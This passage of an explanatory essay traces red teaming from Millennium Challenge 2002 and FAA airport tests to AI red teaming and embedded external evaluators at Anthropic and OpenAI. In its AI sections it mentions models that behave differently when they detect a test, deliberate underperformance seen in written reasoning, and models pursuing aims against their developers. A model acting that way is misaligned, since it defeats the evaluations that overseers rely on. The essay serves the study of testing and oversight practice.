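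Van Riper gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He had relied on couriers and signal lights because he knew that the Americans could intercept electronic messages. The white cell's intelligence staff assumed that Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had bombed its communications network. They expected Red to act as their own side would, much as the Naval War College had when it played Japan.

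The sinkings were simulated on a computer, and a fault in the model helped Red by preventing Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer assessing the damage removed every hit from those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. The result therefore did not depend on the fault, but it came from a single simulated battle. Van Riper also complained that the white cell had let the fleet sail into the Gulf unopposed before play began, but this put the ships within reach of his missiles from the start.

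The white cell ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or a landing ship. According to Van Riper, it reached that figure by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue. Kernan later said he had little choice. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out landings, and they were available for only 36 hours.

After the white cell refloated the fleet, it also took control of the enemy. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to leave its air-defence radars switched on so that Blue could find and destroy them, and the white cell planned to switch off any that survived. The white cell also forbade Red to fire on incoming troop transports. At night, only Blue could start a fight. The director refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, saying this was out of character, and a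 later request failed because Blue's response would have involved information too secret for the exercise.

When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, the white cell had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find Van Riper's character, so the white cell scripted the character's location each day until his planned death on 9 August. By then Van Riper had given up command and was serving only as an adviser.

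He had gone into the exercise as a known sceptic of the ideas it was assessing, and he wanted to expose their weaknesses, but his report is fairly measured. He grades each restriction by how much it harmed the assessment and dismisses several as minor.

His complaints soon reached the press. Kernan responded that the exercise had not been about winning or losing, and that he regretted using the words "free play". General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he absolutely believed the exercise had not been rigged. Officials insisted that it had validated all eleven of its major concepts.

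Joint Forces Command conceded in its own 752-page report, made public about a decade later, that the white cell had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Jones notes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the report called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper's own report stayed classified until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that seeks the release of government records, had asked for it eleven years earlier.

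Refloating the ships was defensible. Organisers can record a defeat and then restart a war game to test something else, and Zenko told Jones that they had to refloat the ships to run the rest of the exercise. The scripted fighting that followed is harder to defend, because it could not show whether the new concepts worked against an enemy who was free to respond.

Zenko nevertheless calls the exercise highly useful. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and went on to set up at least 20 red teams in later commands. The exercise also became a well-known example of the unrealistic thinking it was supposed to promote. But the officials with the power to drop the concepts did not learn from it. Zenko writes that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, and other senior officials were unable or unwilling to hear the bad news.

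### The airport tests

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulated airline security, set up a red team after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. In the 1990s its members ran covert smuggling tests at airports, so nobody had to trust a computer model to understand the findings. Bogdan Dzakovic, whom Zenko describes as the team's head, and his colleagues used simple tactics and a little surveillance, and got through wherever they tried. They recorded the details and reported them to their superiors.

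Little changed. According to Zenko, the agency could send an airline a letter or impose a small fine, and arbitration usually cut the fine to almost nothing. A few months before the September 2001 attacks, another covert test, done with a local Fox television station, exposed weaknesses at Boston's Logan airport, where two of the hijacked flights began. Dzakovic became a whistleblower after the attacks, and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles such complaints, agreed that the public had been in danger. Mal Craghill, reviewing *Red Team* for the Royal Air Force, calls this perhaps the worst of Zenko's examples, because both the airlines and the agency's leaders consistently ignored the findings.

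Zenko is careful not to claim that acting on the tests would have prevented the attacks. The tests had shown that people could get forbidden items past the screeners, not how a hijacking would unfold. The agency still had much firmer evidence than Joint Forces Command had about its fleet, and it did not act. Strong evidence was not enough when the airlines would have had to pay for the remedy and the agency could barely punish them.

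Two of Zenko's success stories had a more favourable arrangement, in which the people who found a problem could also act on it soon and at little expense. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, planners rehearsed what to do if they lost a helicopter, and they lost one during the raid. New York's police commissioner gathers 40 or 50 officials around a table before big events to work through imaginary emergencies. At one such exercise, police who had protected the city's marathon for years learned that the organisers could divert the race to other finish lines.

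### The Pentagon's own verdict

The Defense Science Board looked at the same question in 2003, twelve years before Zenko, and its chairman wrote that the Pentagon's record of using red teams was "mixed at best". The board classified red teams by role, as surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates or senior advisory boards, whereas Zenko classifies them by method.

According to the board, red teams fail when they do not take the job seriously or when they lose their independence to the bureaucracy, sometimes because they try to guess what the sponsor wants. They also fail when they work too far from decision-makers, have too little contact with the blue team, or lose leaders' trust by leaking their findings. Board members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear statement of their task.

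In one red-team programme on missile defence, small groups of young officers and engineers designed ways to defeat the American system without any secret information about it. They built some of their designs and demonstrated several in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether this had much effect on the missile defence programme. The outside red team with the greatest effect was perhaps a 1998 commission on the missile threat, which Congress created and Rumsfeld chaired while he was out of office. The commission had built nothing, but it had political standing. Four years later, Rumsfeld failed to listen to another red team.

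The board judged that Millennium Challenge was more a demonstration than an experiment. Staff from Joint Forces Command told the board that red teams should start earlier, before an organisation has committed money, egos and careers to an idea. But the board warned that heavy criticism too early could kill a promising idea.

Much of the board's advice resembles Zenko's, including protection by senior leaders, independence and careful choice of members. This agreement is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation, because both relied largely on the experience of people who had worked on red teams. The board also noted that the organisations most in need of red teaming often have a culture hostile to it. This makes success stories hard to interpret, because an organisation that welcomes a red team might have noticed its mistakes anyway.

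### The Army's red team school

The Army tried to change that culture through training. Its University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, grew out of the early setbacks in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, a Pentagon review found that groupthink and rigid preconceptions had slowed American commanders there. The school dated its founding to 2005. Zenko, who took its two-week course, said that the school also ran nine-week and sixteen-week versions, and that students visited an art museum to think about Mark Rothko's paintings.

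The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* defines red teaming as "a flexible cognitive approach to thinking and planning". It teaches self-awareness, empathy for other cultures, critical thinking and ways to resist groupthink, and it lists nearly fifty techniques. One is the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has already failed and work out why. The handbook opens with the example of a planning meeting where everyone defers to the boss and a junior member is afraid to mention a problem. Unlike Kriegsspiel, which set players against an opponent, these methods are meant to challenge the planners' own habits of thought.

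In 2020 the Army decided to stop funding the school, which had a budget of $2.5 million, reportedly to free the money for other priorities. In September 2025 it formally removed designated red team posts from its divisions. Garri Hendell, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, in August 2026, blames the Army's return to preparing for large conventional wars. He adds that peacetime units mostly train for well-defined tasks, which give a red team little to do. He thinks the practice may survive informally in some units.

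### Does red teaming improve decisions?

Zenko's evidence cannot settle this because he chose his cases and had no comparison group of similar organisations that made similar decisions without a red team. The airport tests became famous because a disaster followed. Few people write books about warnings that leaders ignored without consequence, or about money they spent on threats that never appeared. Zenko himself said that business consultants tell only their success stories and blame the client for any failure.

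Reviewers who admired the book raised other objections. Cancian thought that it did not fully explain why an organisation needs a separate team instead of more critical thinkers throughout, or settle whether a talent for red teaming is innate or teachable. Frank Hoffman (2015), in *Friendly Fire*, asked why the Marine Corps should train about 20 specialist red teamers when roughly 400 future commanders and planners passed through its schools each year. He worried that officers would leave the hard thinking to the specialists. Hoffman also recalled that General James Amos had met persistent resistance when he tried to introduce red teaming, even though he was head of the Marine Corps.

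Intelligence analysis is the best place to look for measurements. Agencies there use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to counter bias, which include devil's advocacy and contests between a Team A and a Team B. Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 for the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis.

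The few experiments they found had mixed results. In a 2000 study, testing hypotheses in a structured way markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial but had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment tested a method of listing rival explanations and looking for evidence against each. The method reduced the tendency to favour confirming evidence, but only among people who were not professional intelligence analysts.

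Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence papers. The minority that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, as expected, since many of these techniques consist of writing out several possible futures. The comparison did not show that these papers were more often right. One paper included a Team A and Team B debate without making clear whether the analysts really disagreed or were only doing an exercise.

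The results for devil's advocacy were worse. Academic studies cited in the report found that it does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes leaves them more confident in the view they already held. One possible reason is that a group feels its conclusion is justified once it has heard and rejected a staged objection.

A technical test can reassure people in the same way. A review of Zenko's book for the Council on Foreign Relations describes a free service in which the US Department of Homeland Security tried to break into companies' networks. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that the tests covered only a small share of possible weaknesses, but that a company could use "The US government came and checked us" as an excuse for doing nothing more.

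## What did AI companies take from these traditions, and what did they change?

AI companies took red teaming mainly from computer security. In February 2017, specialists in AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism met at a workshop at the University of Oxford to consider how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) summarised the results and urged AI researchers to learn from computer security. It suggested exploring both red teaming and formal verification, the mathematical proof method that Schell had preferred to break-ins. Two of the paper's 26 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were then at OpenAI and later helped to found its rival Anthropic.

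AI companies adopted red teaming much more widely than mathematical proof. Bell and LaPadula defined in two rules what a secure computer must never do, but nobody has defined a harmful answer as exactly, so companies cannot prove that a model will never give one.

By 2022 "red teaming" also meant getting a language model, a program that has learned to write from a large amount of text, to produce something harmful. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The same workers judged whether the replies were harmful. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models.

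DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, automated red teaming that year. One language model wrote questions for another, and a classifier, a program trained on examples of offensive text, picked out the offensive replies. Both this method and the use of crowdworkers could miss problems. Some of the crowdworkers were short of time and kept returning to subjects where they could easily get a harmful reply, and the classifier could recognise only the kinds of offence in its examples.

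President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 made AI red teaming part of American policy, defining it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws included discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour. Developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security or public health had to share their red-team results with the government. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

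OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, to mean testing particular safeguards in detail and collecting data for new tests. It treats other outside work as separate, such as asking experts how far a model would help a novice with dangerous biology. But usage is still loose. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include the people then leading red teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, quotes a definition that also covers harmful capabilities and threats to infrastructure. OpenAI itself lists red teaming as a way to find out whether a model will work against its developers, in a plan of November 2026 quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

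### What changed

| | War game | Penetration test | Devil's advocate | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A plan or a military idea | A computer system | A judgement | A model, or a product built on it |
| Threat model | A particular enemy | An intruder, or a user with an account | None; the danger is a shared bias | Often broad: anyone who might draw harmful behaviour from the model |
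| Team | Officers, officials, country specialists | Security specialists | A colleague with the job of disagreeing | Employees, outside experts, crowdworkers, volunteers, other AI models |
| Access | What the enemy would plausibly know | Whatever the owner agrees to, sometimes including source code | The same evidence as the analysts | Usually the customer's interface; sometimes a version without safeguards |
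| Secrecy from the blue team | Each side hides its plans | Little, but much more in a red team exercise | None | Little from the developers, but the model should not detect the test |
| Who receives the findings | Players and sponsor | The system's owner | Analysts, perhaps their customers | The developer, which largely decides what to publish |
| Success | A counter-move that control accepts | A working break-in | A second look at the conclusion | Behaviour that a person or classifier judges harmful |
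| Repair | A different plan | Corrected code | A revised estimate | More training, filters or limits on use, with no certain cure |

The threat model changed most. Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises, on products including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found that more of them searched broadly for "harmful" behaviour than pursued a specific aim. Harm may also occur without an attacker. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false claim that its customer-service chatbot had made to a passenger who was only asking about fares. The Navy could use physics to narrow its search for weaknesses in its submarines, but nothing similar limits what people may type into a chatbot.

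*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers describes a stage for agreeing terms before the test or for scanning the system around the model, and none of the security papers describes an attack on an AI component. Teams may leave some of their work out of their papers, but these differences suggest that the two professions have had little contact.

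In AI red teaming, the adversary is sometimes the model itself, which developers worry might pursue aims they did not intend. Sinha and colleagues compare this to the threat from a disloyal employee. The NSA team in Eligible Receiver had to hide from the people defending the network. AI testers usually work with the developers' knowledge, but they may need to hide the test from the model, because a model can behave differently when it detects one. OpenAI therefore let some outside testers read the reasoning that its models write out before they answer, which may show signs of deliberate underperformance.

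A harmful reply proves that a model can produce one, just as a successful break-in proves that a computer system can be breached. But someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful, much as an umpire in a war game judges what a bomb has destroyed. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so a team often needs to know how frequently it fails as well as whether it can.

AI models are also harder to repair. Honeywell's engineers could find and correct the faulty check in their processor, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade on adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, and Sinha and colleagues report little progress. A developer also cannot recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download.

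Computer security has a few flaws of this sort, including Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers block the attacks they know about and add other layers of defence to make new ones harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with systems designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail. Schell's security kernel was based on a similar assumption about the programs around it.

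### Four ways to challenge a bank's chatbot

Suppose that a bank is planning a chatbot to answer customers' questions and look up their balances.

A war gamer would begin with a scenario, such as a gang of fraudsters discovering that the chatbot reveals useful details of the bank's procedures. One team would play the gang, and staff from the bank's fraud, legal and press offices would respond over several rounds. A control group would decide how many customers lost money and when the newspapers found out. The bank might learn that nobody has the authority to switch the chatbot off at a weekend, but it would learn much less about whether the fraud would work, because the control group would have decided that.

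The penetration tester would agree a scope with the bank and look for a way in. The chatbot has to connect to the system that holds account records, so he would check whether a logged-in customer could use the chatbot to see another customer's balance. If so, the system definitely has a weakness, and the bank's programmers could probably remove it by making the account system check every request instead of relying on the chatbot to refuse.

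A devil's advocate could do his job without using the software. He might argue that people who contact their bank often have an unusual problem, so a chatbot that handles only the easy questions will save less than planned. He could be right and still fail to persuade anyone, or he could stop a good project with a mistaken argument.

An AI company's red team would hold many conversations with the chatbot, some by hand and some with a program that writes the questions. It would play both confused and dishonest customers and check whether the chatbot invented interest rates, gave abusive replies, revealed private information or helped hide money. After the developers had retrained the model or added a filter, the team would try again with different wording. The team could well have caught a mistake like Air Canada's, while the devil's advocate might have asked who would pay for it.

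A company that supplies a model to a bank generally tests it before the bank has connected it to anything. The company's red team therefore can't examine the model's link to the bank's account system, so a model that passed the company's tests could still be part of an unsafe product.

### Is AI red teaming too narrow?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised form of computer security red teaming. Attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it. AI teams would gain rules of engagement, which state what testers may do, and established procedures for reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it. Opponents want separate reporting centres for AI flaws, and fear that adopting computer security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

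The case for a merger is strong when a model is connected to accounts, files or other software, but weaker when a chatbot gives a distressed person bad advice, because nobody has attacked the system. Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists for harms of that kind, which is sensible but goes far beyond what a security test usually covers.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also think that AI teams concentrate too much on the model, but they want red teaming to do more than improve security. They think it began as an exercise in critical thinking, and that a company misses this purpose if it tests only what it has already built. They would have red teams follow a system through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement, and start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

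This is good practical advice. After Millennium Challenge, staff at Joint Forces Command also called for an earlier start. The historical claim is weaker, because Kriegsspiel taught officers to fight battles and the Multics team attacked a finished product. The questioning of assumptions that Majumdar and colleagues find missing came largely from intelligence analysis and the Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. AI companies borrowed mostly from the people who broke into computers, so they chose a different practice rather than losing the wider one.

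Feffer and colleagues make the more basic complaint that the term "red teaming" is too vague to assure anyone of safety. In the exercises they studied, organisers disagreed about what to test, who should test it and what to do with the results. Organisers of only half the exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", or measures that reassure people without protecting them. They propose that organisers answer a list of questions about the threat model, the team's resources and who is responsible for fixing the problems the team finds.

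They had to rely on what companies disclosed, and they acknowledge that companies may do better work in private. Private work is little help to a regulator, who has to judge the public claim. Keeping the work private also lets a company use a red team as an excuse, as Alan Paller feared organizations would do with the government's free network tests.

Gillespie and colleagues, all researchers at Microsoft, ask whose values decide what counts as harm. Social media companies at first relied on their own engineers to judge offensive posts, and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. For GPT-4, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety teams, which police online content. A red team that finds no problems with any harm on its list can still miss one that nobody thought to include.

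Gillespie and colleagues are also concerned about the workers. Unlike most penetration testers, some AI red teamers spend the day reading hateful or violent text, and Zhang and colleagues note that similar work has caused psychological harm to content moderators. Employees may be unable to refuse an assignment or to speak publicly about what they find. The essay by Gillespie and colleagues offers observations rather than a new study, so it cannot show how common these problems are, and non-disclosure agreements make that hard for anyone to establish.

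### The practitioners' reply

AI red teamers accept much of this criticism. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published by Microsoft's red team in 2025, Blake Bullwinkel and his co-authors start from what a product can do and where people will use it, and they consider ordinary users as well as attackers. They found that simple attacks on a whole system often work better than sophisticated attacks on the model. One product was vulnerable because it used an outdated video-processing component with a type of flaw that security testers had known about for years. This supports Sinha and colleagues' case for testing the system and the model together.

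The Microsoft team distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of questions and so can miss harms that nobody has yet described. Automation lets the team test more, but people still have to judge context and culture. The team also says that the work of securing AI will never be complete, and that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Because Microsoft was describing its own work, the paper is weak evidence that the company's products are safe. But the paper does not present red teaming as a cure-all, which is the claim Feffer and colleagues object to.

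OpenAI has responded to the criticism that red teaming is vague by giving different outsiders different tasks. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked reviewers to examine its method for estimating the most harm a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI changed the method in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Few earlier red teams left such a clear record of whether their advice was followed.

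### Letting the assessors in

Some of these outside assessors review evidence without attacking anything, so they are not red teams in OpenAI's narrow sense. They still face the old difficulty of challenging an organisation that controls what they see. In November 2025, OpenAI's sample contract terms required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing their research, and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

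A year later, access had become as contentious as publication. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release. By then, a company may have been using the model internally for months, and much of the danger depends on how well it monitors that use. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says such late testing could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving the AI company Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development.

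On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions.

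METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of this arrangement. It examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not check the parts of METR's judgement they had most reason to question.

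In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also set out seven principles for assessors that month, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

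Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

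Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, due to start in early December. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

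Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

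The right to describe restrictions is an improvement on what earlier red teams had. Van Riper's report on Millennium Challenge stayed classified for more than two decades, while METR could tell the public within weeks that evidence was missing. Transluce's route to a board committee also resembles the reporting line of the Navy's submarine team, but that team had lasting access and a superior who could order corrections. Transluce has six weeks, and the terms it describes do not require OpenAI to correct anything.

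These assessors also have a public audience, which the submarine team never had. A red team that reports privately can show its sponsor everything, and the sponsor can check the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI want their assessors to reassure the public as well. When a company redacts a report, it may lose nothing itself, but outside readers can be left with little to go on except the assessor's reputation.
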